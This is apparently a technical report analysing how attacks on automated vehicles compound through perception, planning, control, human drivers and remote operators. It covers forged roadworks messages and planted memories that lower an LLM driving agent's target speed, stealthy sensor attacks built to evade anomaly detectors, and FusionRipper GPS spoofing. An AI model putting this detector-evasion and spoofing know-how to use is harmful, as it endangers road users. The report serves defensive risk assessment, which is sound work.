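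Such a cap limits the effect of short errors. At 3.5 metres per second squared, a false target that lasts a tenth of a second changes the speed by little more than 1 km/h. To slow from 80 to 40 km/h, the car has to act on the forged message for at least 3.2 seconds.

Steering errors are harder to tolerate because the sideways drift they cause accumulates. A car at 90 km/h whose heading is wrong by one degree moves sideways at 0.44 metres per second and can reach the lane line in about two seconds. When Chen and colleagues changed Openpilot's target curvature by 3 per cent, the simulated car left its lane or hit a vehicle beside it in all 120 runs that had no safety intervention.

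A controller can also enlarge an error. In a simulation without any attack, Openpilot approached a car travelling at a steady 13.4 metres per second. It braked from 21.7 to 9.6 metres per second in 4.7 seconds, well below the other car's speed, and its speed then kept fluctuating. The drop is slightly larger than the one from 80 to 40 km/h. Nobody tested whether Openpilot would respond as abruptly to a new speed limit.

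Road conditions limit how hard a car can brake and turn. Koopman, Osyk and Weast (2019), in *Autonomous Vehicles Meet the Physical World*, point out that a car in a bend uses some of its grip to turn and has less left for braking, and that downhill slopes and worn or overheated brakes also lengthen the stopping distance. In the Openpilot simulations, halving the road friction made little difference to how well the safety interventions worked. When friction was reduced by 75 per cent, roughly the level of an icy road, the interventions prevented 18 per cent of the accidents caused by false curvature, compared with 47 per cent on a dry road.

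The cars behind have controllers too. A typical adaptive cruise control sets its acceleration roughly as

acceleration = *k*₁ × (gap − *τ* × own speed) + *k*₂ × (speed of the car ahead − own speed)

where *τ* is the time gap it tries to keep and *k*₁ and *k*₂ set how strongly it reacts. By the criterion in *A unified dynamical modeling framework for cruise control and adaptive cruise control* (2026), a line of such cars damps a small disturbance if *k*₂*τ* + ½*k*₁*τ*² is at least 1. Values fitted to commercial systems fall below 1, so each car brakes a little more than the one in front. *The Unscented Kalman Filter for Nonlinear Parameter Identification of Adaptive Cruise Control* (2023) found the same instability in data from a standard 2019 SUV, and *SSP-DMGTimeNet* (2026) cites tests on real vehicles in which some production systems amplified disturbances.

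Whether a speed disturbance grows or shrinks as it passes down a line of cars depends on the controller's design. With the controller in *Adaptive Estimation-Based Safety-Critical Cruise Control of Vehicular Platoons* (2023), a disturbance of 0.2 metres per second shrank to 0.037 by the third following car. That result is for a small disturbance and may not hold for a drop of 40 km/h. If the controller amplifies disturbances, the hardest braking in the roadworks example could occur several cars back, where a test with one follower would miss it.

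### What the safety check tests

The table applies typical safety-check rules to a plan to brake from 80 to 40 km/h at 3 metres per second squared.

| Rule | What the check compares | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Distance | The gap to the car ahead with the gap required | Passes, because the road ahead is empty |
| Acceleration | Braking of 3 m/s² with a cap of, say, 3.5 | Passes |
| Jerk | How quickly the braking builds up with a cap | Passes if the braking builds up gradually |
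| Road geometry | The speed with the highest safe speed for the bend | Passes, because the car is slowing down |
| Traffic law | 40 km/h with the speed limit | Passes whether the limit is 40 or 80 |

The last row shows that better information would not be enough. A speed limit is a maximum, so even a check that knew the true limit would allow the car to drive at 40.

A rule against hard braking on an empty road would address this case. If the rule capped braking at 1.5 metres per second squared, slowing from 80 to 40 km/h would take 7.4 seconds and 123 metres, compared with 53 metres at 3.5 metres per second squared. The driver behind would have more time to react, but the car might enter real roadworks too fast if it detected them late. The rule would also need an exception for obstacles, which an attacker might exploit with a phantom obstacle.

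### A formal safety envelope

The best-known formal version of the distance rule is Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, which Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017), of the driver-assistance company Mobileye, proposed in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*. It requires a car to stay far enough behind the one in front to stop in time even if that car brakes hard. The minimum gap is

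*d* = *vρ* + ½*aρ*² + (*v* + *aρ*)²/(2*b*) − *w*²/(2*B*)

or zero if the result is negative. Here *v* is the speed of the rear car and *w* that of the front car. During the response time *ρ*, the rear car may still accelerate at up to *a*. It then brakes at *b* or harder, while the front car brakes at *B* at most.

Suppose both cars are travelling at 80 km/h and can brake equally hard, and the rear car responds after 1.5 seconds without accelerating. The last two terms cancel, and the minimum gap is 33 metres. More cautious assumptions about acceleration and braking increase the gap to 66 metres, even with a response time of one second. In this case, the rear car accelerates at 2 metres per second squared before responding and then brakes at 4, while the front car brakes at 8. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues acknowledge the trade-off between caution and traffic flow. If the rear car assumed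 that the front car could stop instantly, it would be safe but would obstruct normal traffic.

A car that keeps the prescribed following distance, and brakes as required when the gap becomes too small, provably will not hit the car in front as long as the assumptions hold. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) formally verified the distance rules for cars travelling in the same direction and in opposite directions.

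Koopman and colleagues found that the original formula can miss a collision when the rear car brakes harder than the front car, because it compares only where the two cars come to rest. Suppose the rear car is travelling at 30 m/s and brakes at 8 m/s² after half a second, while the front car is travelling at 20 m/s and brakes at 3 m/s². The formula gives a safe distance of less than 5 metres, but the cars need almost 19 to avoid touching while both are braking. Koopman and colleagues add a term for such cases.

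The proof also depends on correct measurements. Chen and colleagues simulate an attack on the distance measurement used by automatic emergency braking. Their system divides the distance to the car ahead by the closing speed to get the time to collision. At 50 mph, it starts to brake when this time falls below 5.9 seconds and brakes fully below 2.3 seconds. If the car ahead is 18 metres away and travelling at 30 mph, the time to collision is 2.0 seconds, so the system should brake fully. The attack adds 38 metres to the measured distance at this range, which raises the calculated time to 6.3 seconds, and the system does not brake.

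The table shows how many accidents emergency braking prevented when it was the only protection. Without any protection, every attacked run ended in an accident.

| What the attack falsified | Emergency braking used the false data | Emergency braking had an independent sensor |
|---|---|---|
| Distance to the car ahead | 19% | 100% |
| Curvature of the path | 40% | 41% |
| Both | 26% | 42% |

An independent sensor completely solved the distance problem but hardly helped with steering, which emergency braking does not control. The figures come from six simulated scenarios. Even without an attack, Openpilot crashed in 12 of 120 runs, mostly when the car ahead stopped suddenly.

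Caps on commands were less useful. Adding them to a simulated driver's reactions raised the share of accidents prevented from 40 to 45 per cent when the attack falsified distances, but lowered it from 69 to 38 per cent when the attack falsified both values. Chen and colleagues attribute the poorer results of combined protections to emergency braking overriding the driver, but that cannot explain the drop to 38 per cent, because emergency braking was off in both sets of runs.

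### The gap behind the braking car

None of these rules protects the car targeted by the forged message from being hit from behind. Responsibility-Sensitive Safety makes the rear car responsible for keeping a safe gap, so the attack can cause a rear-end collision only if that car is too close, reacts too slowly or brakes too weakly.

Suppose the car slows from 80 to 40 km/h, and the follower starts at the same speed and brakes equally hard after a reaction time *t*. The follower goes through the same changes of speed, only later, so the gap shrinks by the difference between the two speeds multiplied by the delay:

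gap lost = 11.1 m/s × *t*

Suppose two cars are travelling at 40 km/h, 30 metres apart, and both brake at 3.5 metres per second squared. If the follower takes 1.5 seconds to react, it travels 16.7 metres before braking and stops in time. If it takes 3 seconds, it travels 33.3 metres before braking and hits the car ahead while moving about 17 km/h faster.

Deceleration does not appear in the formula because both cars brake equally hard, but in practice it matters a great deal. If the car slows gently at 1 metre per second squared and the follower brakes at 3, even a 3-second delay shrinks the gap by less than 7 metres. If the car brakes at 3.5 and the follower brakes at only 2, perhaps because of worn tyres, a 1.5-second delay uses up almost the whole 30-metre gap.

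The same formula puts the speeds from Eslami and Yu's two cases in perspective.

| Case | Change in target speed | Reaction time that uses up a 30 m gap |
|---|---|---|
| False infrastructure information, high-speed road | 90 to 36 km/h | 2.0 s |
| Planted memory | 80 to 40 km/h | 2.7 s |
| False infrastructure information, another high-speed road | 90 to 54 km/h | 3.0 s |
| False infrastructure information, residential road | 45 to 9 km/h | 3.0 s |

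These times assume that the car brakes to the new target without pausing and that the follower brakes equally hard. But the planted memory may not cause sudden braking, because a car that recalls the false fault at the start of a trip may never speed up beyond the lower target. Whether the lower target speeds were dangerous therefore depends on traffic that Eslami and Yu did not simulate.

The danger also depends on who receives the message. If the car behind receives the same forged speed limit and acts on it, both cars slow down at about the same time and the gap between them hardly changes. The situation is dangerous when the car in front acts on the message and the driver behind doesn't know about it.

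### False feedback from inside the car

A controller can also drive the car at the wrong speed with a correct target if its measurements are false. Suppose an attacker on the car's internal network makes the reported speed 10 km/h too low. The controller speeds the car up until the reported speed matches the target, so the car travels 10 km/h too fast. A safety check that uses the same reported speed doesn't detect the error.

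Eslami and Yu expect false reports of speed, steering or braking to affect the agents as well, for example by making the Driving Strategy Agent switch to a mode meant for a damaged car, but they did not test this.

*Stealthy Cyber-Attacks on Vehicle Lateral Dynamics* (Eslami, Yu and Pirani, 2026) analyses hidden attacks on steering and stability control. In a replay attack, the attacker feeds the controller recordings of earlier normal driving. In a covert attack, the attacker changes the commands and alters the sensor reports to hide the effect. A zero-dynamics attack uses motions that do not show up in the car's measurements.

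Whether the zero-dynamics attack works depends largely on which sensors the car uses. In the model, a car that measures both its rate of turn and its sideways acceleration has no hidden motion. If it measures only the rate of turn, the hidden motion dies away. If it measures only sideways acceleration, the hidden motion can grow when the rear tyres have too little grip relative to the front. For this to happen in the simulated hatchback, the rear tyres would have to lose about 23 per cent of their cornering stiffness.

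When the actuators reach their maximum, they distort the precise signal that a zero-dynamics attack depends on, which exposes the attack and limits its effect. Replay attacks are largely unaffected, and a covert attacker who knows the limits can stay within them. Once the tyres reach their limit, more steering no longer produces proportionally more sideways force, so the car may recover slowly even after the attack stops.

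In simulation, the replayed data looked normal even though the car's real motion was abnormal. The covert attack left slight differences in the reported data because its simplified model did not fully match the car. Eslami and colleagues did not test whether a detector would flag these differences.

### When an attack can stay undetected

An anomaly detector compares sensor data with the data expected when the car is behaving normally. In *Attacks on Perception-Based Control Systems*, Khazraei, Pfister and Pajic (2022) asked when an attack could evade every possible detector. They call an attack *ε*-stealthy if no detector's alarm rate under attack exceeds its false alarm rate by more than *ε*. If *ε* is 0.01, a detector that raises false alarms 5 per cent of the time would raise an alarm at most 6 per cent of the time during the attack.

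The attacker makes the sensors report a slightly shifted position. If a centred car appears too far to the right, the controller steers left until the car appears centred. As long as the false shift grows in a way that fits the car's dynamics, the reported positions look like ordinary lane keeping while the real car drifts out of its lane.

An attack can more easily push a car off course undetected when two conditions hold. The first is that small errors grow without control, as the error in a car's sideways position does when its heading is slightly wrong. The second is that, with control, the car quickly returns to its intended position, which removes traces of the attack from the reported data. A better controller can therefore make an attack harder to detect. Less accurate perception can make it harder to hide the attack, but it also makes the car drive worse when there is no attack.

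Khazraei and colleagues simulated an attack on lane keeping at 90 km/h with two standard detectors. In 1,000 runs, the car left the centre of its lane, but alarms were no more frequent during the attack than before it. Their simplified model and starting values imply a drift of only about 2.5 centimetres per second, so a car with 85 centimetres to spare would take more than half a minute to reach the line.

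The attacker in this theory knows the car's dynamics and can falsify the camera images and the other sensor data consistently. Khazraei and colleagues doubt that physical spoofing could falsify the images this way, so a patch beside the road is not enough. The result also covers only detectors that rely on the falsified data, so an unaltered second camera could still reveal the drift. A car may be vulnerable to a hidden attack even when the theory's conditions are not met, because they are sufficient but not necessary.

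A detector with reliable information limits the harm. *Risk Assessment for Nonlinear Cyber-Physical Systems under Stealth Attacks* (2024) uses the alarm threshold to define which false data an attacker can inject unnoticed, and works out which states the system could reach as a result. A lower threshold restricts the attacker more but causes more false alarms.

An attacker may not need a detailed model of the car. *Model-Free Generative Stealthy Attacks on Safety-Critical Vehicle Cyber-Physical Systems* (2026) describes an attack that works from recordings of normal driving and alters data from only some of the sensors. *Model-Free Stealthy Attack on Vehicle Systems and Its Implications for ISO/SAE 21434* (2026) points out that needing inside knowledge makes an attack look less feasible in a TARA. If recordings are enough, a feasibility rating that assumes the attacker needs a full model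 is too low. The attacker still needs access to the sensor data inside the car, which the sender of the forged roadworks message does not have.

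## The human driver as a stage

In the Level 0 version of the roadworks example, the driver hears the false limit of 40 km/h and decides whether to brake. A driver who trusts the road sign showing 80 km/h stops the error. One who slows to 40 km/h passes it on, and one who brakes sharply while looking around for the roadworks makes it worse.

To stop an error, a driver has to notice that something is odd, realise that the information is wrong, and act in time. Drivers who notice something odd often fail at one of the later steps.

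### Misleading navigation

In a 2018 experiment, researchers asked 40 people, half in the United States and half in China, to deliver packages in a simulated Budapest by following Google Maps on a phone. The researchers sent the phone false positions, so its turn instructions matched the roads around the driver but led to the wrong place. The participants thought they were testing the simulator's usability. They drove the same route up to four times, first on a rainy night and last on a clear day, when the deception should have been easiest to spot.

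Only two of the 40 drivers recognised the attack. Both saw that the phone showed a local road while they were on a highway. The other 38 drove to the wrong destination all four times. Almost everyone noticed the phone lose its signal for about 30 seconds at the start, but they carried on, and most said afterwards that they were used to navigation faults.

Two detections among 40 people are consistent with a true detection rate of about 1 to 17 per cent. The set-up also favoured the attack. The street names were Hungarian, the participants steered with a keyboard and mouse, and one remarked that nobody fears a crash in a game. The American participants rated their use of navigation at 7.9 out of 10 in unfamiliar places but 4.6 in familiar ones, so the result is weak evidence about commuters.

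Reaching the wrong address is also not an unsafe outcome. In a separate computer search, the researchers found a false route with a wrong-way stretch for 599 of 600 recorded taxi trips. The route in the simulator had no such stretch, so the experiment does not show whether a driver who overlooks a street name would also miss a no-entry sign or oncoming headlights.

### False warnings

In *A simulator study assessing the effectiveness of training and warning systems*, Wang, Parker and colleagues (2024) exposed 32 drivers aged 18 to 26 to three simulated attacks: a siren with no emergency vehicle nearby, false "check engine" and airbag lights, and a car that weaved between lanes by itself. Half the drivers had received 10 to 15 minutes of training on cyberattacks beforehand. The table shows average speeds just before each event and in the roughly 27 seconds after it.

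| Event | Untrained drivers | Trained drivers |
|---|---|---|
| None | 39.9 → 43.9 mph | 38.6 → 43.5 mph (before their training) |
| False siren | 41.5 → 33.9 mph | 38.6 → 25.7 mph |
| False dashboard lights | 39.9 → 39.0 mph | 38.4 → 32.1 mph |
| Car weaves between lanes | 39.0 → 29.2 mph | 39.3 → 24.5 mph |

Drivers sped up by 4 or 5 mph on this stretch when there was no event, so even the untrained drivers with the dashboard lights, who kept a nearly constant speed, may have been reacting mildly.

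Wang and colleagues count slowing down and pulling over as good responses. They are good responses when the car is weaving, because something really is wrong with its motion. But when the siren or warning light is false, a driver who slows down lets the false signal change the car's speed. By that measure, training made the drivers more vulnerable. With training, they slowed by 6 mph instead of 1 for the dashboard lights and by 13 mph instead of 8 for the siren, although the difference for the siren could be due to chance.

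Trained drivers also braked hard more often after the siren. The study defines hard braking as more than 0.45 g, or 4.4 metres per second squared, well above the threshold of 3 suggested for the roadworks example. It reports hard braking for 27 per cent of the time with training and 11 per cent without. These figures can hardly be literal shares of time, because braking that hard for 27 per cent of 27 seconds would slow a car by about 70 mph. They are better evidence of which group braked hard more often than of how long the braking lasted.

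Half the drivers, some trained and some not, also received a message about five seconds into each event. For the siren and the lights, the message said only that their comfort might suffer, and it had no clear effect on speed. For the weaving car, it told them to slow down and prepare to pull over, and they slowed by 15 mph, compared with 9 mph for drivers who got no message. An attacker might therefore influence drivers more with a false instruction than with a vague alarm, though the instruction here matched what the drivers could see the car doing.

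Parker, Zhang and colleagues noted in an earlier analysis of the experiment, *How do drivers respond to vehicle cyberattacks?* (2022), that drivers looked at the messages but did not necessarily act on them. Some pulled over for the siren, drove on when it stopped, and pulled over again when it restarted.

Instructions had a similar effect in a test on real roads. In *Impact of Cyber Threat Awareness on Driver Response*, 50 people drove a medium-heavy truck whose instrument cluster came under attack. Drivers given no warning took 30.3 seconds on average to react. A warning that an attack was possible cut this to 16.1 seconds, and a warning with a simple response procedure cut it to 7.5. Every driver given the procedure stopped, and the ordinary drivers among them needed 224 metres to do so, compared with 828 for those given no warning.

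A driver who has learned to stop promptly breaks the attack chain if the attacker wants to hide a real fault, but completes it if the attacker wants a truck stationary in moving traffic. Training drivers to compare the warning with other evidence would help in both cases. In *Behavioral, System, and Informational Cyberattacks*, trained drivers looked at information relevant to the attack more often than drivers who had received placebo training. None of these experiments measured whether repeated false warnings lead drivers to ignore a genuine one.

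### Taking over from automation

A false takeover request makes an unprepared person start driving at a moment the attacker chooses. Drivers may also take over without a request. *Under pressure* (Payre, Perelló-March and Birrell, 2023) reports this from a simulator study in which 37 participants did a word-search puzzle while a Level 3 car drove on a motorway. In one trip, a message on the central screen demanded £200 to release their personal data. In another, the turn signals silently failed to appear on the displays. The automation drove normally throughout.

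Nine of 33 drivers took over after the ransom demand and six of 32 after the silent failure, a difference that could be due to chance. Nobody took over on the trip without a failure. One driver crashed about four seconds after the ransom demand appeared. The message did not affect how the car drove, so the danger came entirely from the driver's reaction, which makes this a clear case of a driver enlarging an error. One crash in nine takeovers is too little data to estimate a rate.

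The drivers who took over trusted the automation less than those who did not. The car was driving properly, so the trusting drivers were right not to intervene. If the car's cameras had missed a stop sign, drivers with the same trust would have left the error uncorrected. An analyst therefore can't judge whether high trust is good or bad without knowing which part of the vehicle is at fault.

*Investigating drivers' responses to cyber-attacks while conducting non-driving related tasks* (Ban and Jeon, 2025) measured the effect of workload. In the study, 45 people rode in a simulated Level 4 car at 55 mph. They were split into three groups: one with no other task, one typing on a laptop, and one typing while playing a spoken word game. Each person received six attack messages on the central screen, with a beep, and had to respond by pressing a pedal.

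People with no other task took 3.8 seconds to react, and those in the other two groups took about 4.6. At that speed, a car travels 20 metres in the extra 0.8 seconds. The groups differed far more in their knowledge of the traffic. On questions about the road situation, the first group scored 84 per cent, and the other two scored 29 and 30. A driver who brakes after 4.6 seconds without knowing what is behind the car has reacted fairly quickly but may still cause a collision. Reaction time alone is therefore a poor measure of whether a driver can stop an error safely.

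Participants responded no faster to messages about safety, such as a false report that the car was going too fast, than to messages about personal data. They may have been responding to the beep rather than the message. They knew that alerts would come, so drivers on a real road would probably take longer to respond. The statistical test treats the 270 responses as independent although they came from 45 people, which makes the 0.8-second delay look more certain than it is.

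Attack studies often model the driver as a fixed delay. *Strategic Safety-Critical Attacks Against an Advanced Driver Assistance System* (2022) assumes that the driver acts 2.5 seconds after an alert or a noticeable anomaly. The table compares this delay with the measured times.

| Source | Situation | Response time | Distance at 60 mph |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Strategic Safety-Critical Attacks* | Assumed for a simulated driver | 2.5 s | 67 m |
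| Ban and Jeon | Expected alert, no other task | 3.8 s | 102 m |
| Ban and Jeon | Expected alert, one or two other tasks | 4.6 s | 123 m |
| *Impact of Cyber Threat Awareness* | Attack on instruments, driver has a procedure | 7.5 s | 202 m |
| *Impact of Cyber Threat Awareness* | Attack on instruments, driver unwarned | 30.3 s | 812 m |

The situations are too different to rank. A strange instrument reading is less urgent than a car that accelerates by itself, for which the typical response time is under 1.5 seconds, according to the same attack study. The study simulated an alert driver to make the attack harder. This is a sensible way to show that an attack can beat a good driver, but it underestimates risk because it assumes that the driver always notices and responds. In Payre and colleagues' experiment, most drivers either did not notice the failures or chose not to intervene.

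Drivers do not always need to recognize an attack to respond to it safely. Colorado State University's *Take the wheel or let the car drive autonomously?* describes simulator drivers who mistook a cyberattack for a fault in the car. Slowing down because the steering seems faulty protects a driver as much as slowing down because of a suspected attack. However, a driver who mistakes a forged speed limit for a genuine one does not get this protection.

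### The same false limit, displayed or obeyed

The table compares the two versions of the roadworks example.

| Step | Car obeys the limit | Car only displays it |
|---|---|---|
| Accepting the limit | The planner uses 40 km/h | The driver has to notice and believe it |
| Contradicting evidence | Helps only if the software compares the message with the sign for 80 | The driver may see the sign, the empty road or other traffic |
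| Change of speed | Follows from the planner and the controller | Varies from one driver to the next |
| Last protection for the car behind | The following driver | The first driver can check the mirror, then the following driver |

Even a driver who believes the limit may not slow to it. Wang and colleagues told participants to obey a 35 mph limit, but the participants averaged 39 to 44 mph on the drive without an attack. An analyst therefore needs the distribution of drivers' speeds after the message and, for the braking calculation, how quickly they slow down.

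A car that obeys seems obviously more dangerous, but this depends on how many cars get the message. Call a pair of cars risky if only the front one slows for the false limit. If a share *q* of cars slow down, independently of one another, the share of risky pairs is

*q* × (1 − *q*)

Suppose 10 per cent of cars receive the message. If they all obey it, 9 per cent of pairs are risky. If they only display it and half their drivers slow down, *q* is 0.05 and just under 5 per cent of pairs are risky. If every car receives the message, no pairs are risky when the cars obey it, because they all slow down together, but a quarter of pairs are risky when the cars only display it. These are not collision rates, since the following driver can still brake and people may slow more gently than software. Drivers also copy the traffic around them, and the formula does not account for this.

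The experiments above do not show how many drivers would believe a language-model assistant. Eslami and Yu measured what the agents proposed, with no human driver, and the navigation and dashboard experiments used maps, symbols and fixed messages. A driver can ask an assistant why the limit has changed, and the reply could either expose the error or make it more convincing.

*Reliable and transparent in-vehicle agents lead to higher behavioral trust*, a simulator experiment with 30 people, suggests that drivers rely more on an assistant when it is right. After months of good advice, a driver might check a false speed limit less carefully, but this is an inference. To test it directly, researchers could give drivers the same false limit from a dashboard symbol and from an assistant, with a real 80 sign in view, and record their speed.

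### Remote operators

Driverless cars can also depend on people outside them. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) explains that the company's remote agents answer questions from the driving software, which can use or reject their advice. The agents do not steer the cars or watch them continuously. The median one-way connection delay is 150 milliseconds to centres in the United States and 250 milliseconds to centres abroad, a small part of the time a person needs to look at a scene and reply.

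A remote agent can introduce an error that the car had avoided. On 12 January 2026 in Austin, an empty Waymo car stopped for a school bus with flashing red lights and extended stop arms. According to the US National Transportation Safety Board's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), the car sent a remote agent in Michigan a query about whether this was a school bus with active signals. The agent answered "No", and the car drove past the bus. No crash occurred, and the findings are preliminary.

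Every operator that Senator Markey's office questioned said its cars would ignore dangerous advice, but after this case the office doubts that. A car requests advice when its own perception is uncertain, so it would have to rely on the same uncertain evidence to reject a wrong answer. There is also no obvious reason the safety check would stop the car, since driving past a bus without active signals is allowed.

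Overload is a different failure, in which the answer may be right but comes too late. On 20 December 2025, a fire at a substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco. Waymo's cars treat dark traffic lights as four-way stops, but sometimes ask for confirmation first. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) reports that the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but that a spike in these requests created a backlog and the delays added to congestion.

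The city's account is more severe. The San Francisco County Transportation Authority's *Autonomous vehicle driving in South of Market*, a report of a March 2026 hearing, says that more than 1,500 Waymo cars stalled at junctions or in traffic lanes. People had to retrieve cars by hand at least 63 times. Waymo cars delayed an ambulance by 40 minutes and blocked firefighters on their way to two fires. It is unclear how many of the stalled cars were waiting for an answer and how many were stuck in the general gridlock.

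Such a queue can form at Waymo. By its own figures, the company had about 70 agents on duty worldwide for 3,000 cars in February 2026, or one for every 43. If 1,500 cars requested help at once and each request took an assumed 30 seconds to answer, all 70 agents working on nothing else would need almost 11 minutes to clear the queue. At the hearing, Waymo declined to give the ratio of remote operators to its operating fleet.

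No attacker was involved, but a distortion that lowers the confidence of many cars' software at once could overload the same human agents without making any car's model of its surroundings wrong. A test with one car and one waiting agent would miss this. Waymo's remedy is to send its cars information about regional power cuts so that they cross junctions with unlit traffic lights more decisively. This shortens the queue of requests, but humans also check fewer of the decisions that the software used to flag as uncertain.

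## Calculating how stages compound

An attack chain compounds both the probability of success and the size of the error. The probability that the attack succeeds at every stage falls with each added stage, unless success at that stage is certain. The error can shrink or grow at each stage. An analyst has to calculate the two separately, because an attack that usually fails may still put a car in the oncoming lane when it works.

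### The probability that every link holds

For a chain of four links, the chain rule of probability gives

P(crash) = P(*L*₁) × P(*L*₂ | *L*₁) × P(*L*₃ | *L*₁, *L*₂) × P(*L*₄ | *L*₁, *L*₂, *L*₃)

The vertical bar means "given that", so each factor after the first is the probability that a link holds given that all the earlier links held. The table applies the rule to the roadworks example, with invented values.

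| Link | Probability, given the earlier links | Product so far |
|---|---|---|
| The car accepts the forged message | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| The planner adopts the false limit and the safety check passes the plan | 0.8 | 0.4 |
| The car brakes harder than the chosen threshold | 0.9 | 0.36 |
| The car behind hits it | 0.02 | 0.0072 |

The last value has to describe drivers following a car that brakes hard on an open road. Ordinary rear-end collision statistics would be a poor source for it, because drivers can usually see why the car in front is braking.

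A probability of 0.0072 is about one crash in 139 exposures. If 100 cars receive the message and their outcomes are independent, the probability of at least one crash is

1 − (1 − 0.0072)¹⁰⁰ ≈ 51 per cent

Now suppose that a stronger attacker has one chance to plant the false limit in a map that all 100 cars use, and that the cars run the same software. The first two links then hold for every car or for none. With probability 0.4 they hold, and each car then has a crash probability of 0.9 × 0.02 = 0.018. The probability of at least one crash is

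0.4 × [1 − (1 − 0.018)¹⁰⁰] ≈ 33 per cent

The expected number of crashes is 0.72 in both cases. The shared entry makes it more likely that no car crashes, but it also raises the probability of three or more crashes from about 4 per cent to about 11 per cent. The same calculation applies to one car that stores a false entry and makes 100 trips.

The uncertainties in the four values also multiply. Suppose the values could plausibly range from 0.3 to 0.7, 0.6 to 0.95, 0.8 to 0.95, and 0.005 to 0.05. Their product then ranges from 0.0007 to 0.03, a 44-fold difference. The last value alone varies by a factor of ten, so measuring how following drivers respond would improve the estimate more than another test of the planner. That value also depends on the attacker, who might wait for a car with another close behind it. If waiting raises the value from 0.02 to 0.1, the whole chain becomes five times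 as likely.

### Gain, thresholds and feedback

The gain of a stage is the size of the error it passes on divided by the size of the error it receives. Gains multiply, so a 10-centimetre error becomes 15 centimetres after two stages with gains of 0.5 and 3. The forged message in Eslami and Yu's experiment lowered the speed limit by 40 km/h. The agent's target speed fell by 54 km/h in one high-speed scenario and 36 km/h in the other. If both scenarios used that message, the gains were 1.35 and 0.9, so the same stage can enlarge an error in one situation and reduce it in another.

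Many stages also have thresholds, such as the number of detections needed to open a track or the free width below which Apollo's planner stops the car. An analyst therefore can't assume that halving the distortion will halve the effect, because the effect may disappear or stay the same.

Attackers can evade a detector by keeping each false reading below its threshold. *High-Order Liquid Evidence Encoding for Gradual GNSS Spoofing Detection in Autonomous Driving* (Sabir, Pang and Ashraf, 2026) studies false satellite positions that drift slowly. Each position looks plausible, but the movement it implies differs more and more from what the car's own sensors measure. The paper's detector tracks how this difference changes over time. In one dataset it caught both attacks within four samples of their start, though two attacks are too few to establish a detection rate.

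Feedback occurs when a stage's output affects its next input. A simple model is

next error = *g* × current error + new error

where *g* is the gain of one pass through the loop. Suppose each pass adds 1 centimetre. With *g* = 0.9, the error levels off at 10 centimetres. With *g* = 1 it reaches 50 centimetres after 50 passes, and with *g* = 1.1 it reaches 11.6 metres. A slight change in how well the car corrects itself can therefore matter much more than the size of the original distortion.

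In *LaWanle*, Gao, Gao and colleagues (2026) measured how errors shrink and grow in learned driving models that were not under attack. They collected 269 turns from three simulators built from real recordings. In one simulator, they started each turn from slightly different positions, headings and speeds. The models had corrected the differences in heading and speed by the time the car was 10 metres from the junction. A fifth to a half of the sideways offset remained at the entrance. Inside the junction, however, small heading errors often grew until the car left the road.

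Two experiments tested the cause. In the first, rotating the car by 4 degrees at the junction entrance made three models fail 3 of 17, 5 of 27 and 14 of 44 turns that they had previously passed. Rotating it the other way caused no failures. In the second, rotating each plan by the car's current heading error, typically 1 or 2 degrees, rescued 36 of 71 failed turns. Rotations of the same size in a random direction rescued only three.

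The gain therefore depends on where the error occurs and in which direction. A distortion that turns the car slightly may have no effect on the approach to a junction but cause a crash if it occurs a few metres later. Sideways shifts of 5 centimetres at the entrance caused only one failure in 176 runs, but shifts this small don't show that position errors in general are harmless.

### FusionRipper: a position error that feeds itself

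Highly automated cars usually combine several sources to find their position on a map, partly so that one bad source cannot mislead them. *Drift with Devil* (Shen, Won and colleagues, 2020) tested whether false GPS signals could still mislead these cars. The attack, called FusionRipper, mainly targeted the fusion software in Apollo, which combines GPS, motion sensors and a lidar system that matches laser scans to a map.

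The software uses a Kalman filter, which predicts the car's position from its motion and then corrects the prediction with each new measurement. In one dimension, the correction is

new estimate = prediction + *K* × (measurement − prediction), with *K* = *P*/(*P* + *R*)

Here *P* is the uncertainty of the prediction and *R* that of the measurement, both expressed as variances. If *R* is 1 and *P* is 0.25, then *K* is 0.2, and the estimate moves a fifth of the way towards the measured position. If noisy sensors raise *P* to 4, *K* rises to 0.8, and the same false GPS position has four times the weight.

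The filter also has an outlier test, which typically rejects a measurement if (measurement − prediction)²/(*P* + *R*) is above 3.84. In the same example, the rise in *P* doubles the largest difference that passes the test, from 2.2 to 4.4. An uncertain filter therefore accepts larger false positions and gives them more weight. Lidar could correct the error, but its measurements count for less when their own uncertainty is high.

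Lidar usually corrects the error introduced by a false GPS position. The first false position could move Apollo's estimate by at most 6 centimetres, and five lidar measurements pulled it back before the next GPS position arrived. During an uncertain period, however, the estimate can move so far that the correct lidar positions fail the outlier test, and the filter discards them instead of using them to correct the estimate.

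From that point the error compounds. The filter compares each new GPS position with an estimate that is already wrong, so a position even farther from the truth can pass the test. The false positions probably also distort the filter's estimate of sideways speed, which would push the position estimate further off between measurements. In the simple model, *g* has risen above 1. The measured deviations grew roughly exponentially, much as they did when the researchers removed all the lidar data.

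The steering then responds to the false estimate by moving the vehicle in the opposite direction. On a local road, a deviation of about 0.9 metres is enough to leave the road, and 2.4 metres is enough to enter the oncoming lane.

The researchers first looked for the worst result in each ten-second window of a real four-minute recording. Even the most harmful false positions moved the estimate by more than 2 metres in only 14 per cent of the windows. In a simulated recording without sensor noise, they never moved it by more than 8 centimetres. The vulnerability therefore comes from ordinary sensor noise, which the attacker cannot control or directly see.

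But an attacker can wait for a vulnerable window. Two minutes contain twelve ten-second windows. If each has an independent 14 per cent chance of being vulnerable, the chance that at least one is vulnerable is 1 − 0.86¹² = 84 per cent. This is a rough estimate, because uncertain periods probably cluster and a real attack can last longer than ten seconds. The table shows the success rates that Shen, Won and colleagues measured, mostly for attacks of up to two minutes.

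| Test | Off the road | Into the oncoming lane |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest result in six recordings, with the best settings for each | 97% | 91.3% |
| Average with settings chosen from other recordings | 84.2% | 80.7% |
| One recording, fusion software alone | 98.0% | 97.0% |
| Same recording, with Apollo's steering response | 97.0% | 93.9% |
| Same recording, random false positions | 3.7% | 0.2% |

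The second row is the best guide to a real attack, because an attacker cannot know in advance which settings will work best on a particular trip. The comparison with random false positions shows that timing and gradual growth matter a lot. Including the steering response lowered the success rate only slightly, so the car's own corrections did not stop the error.

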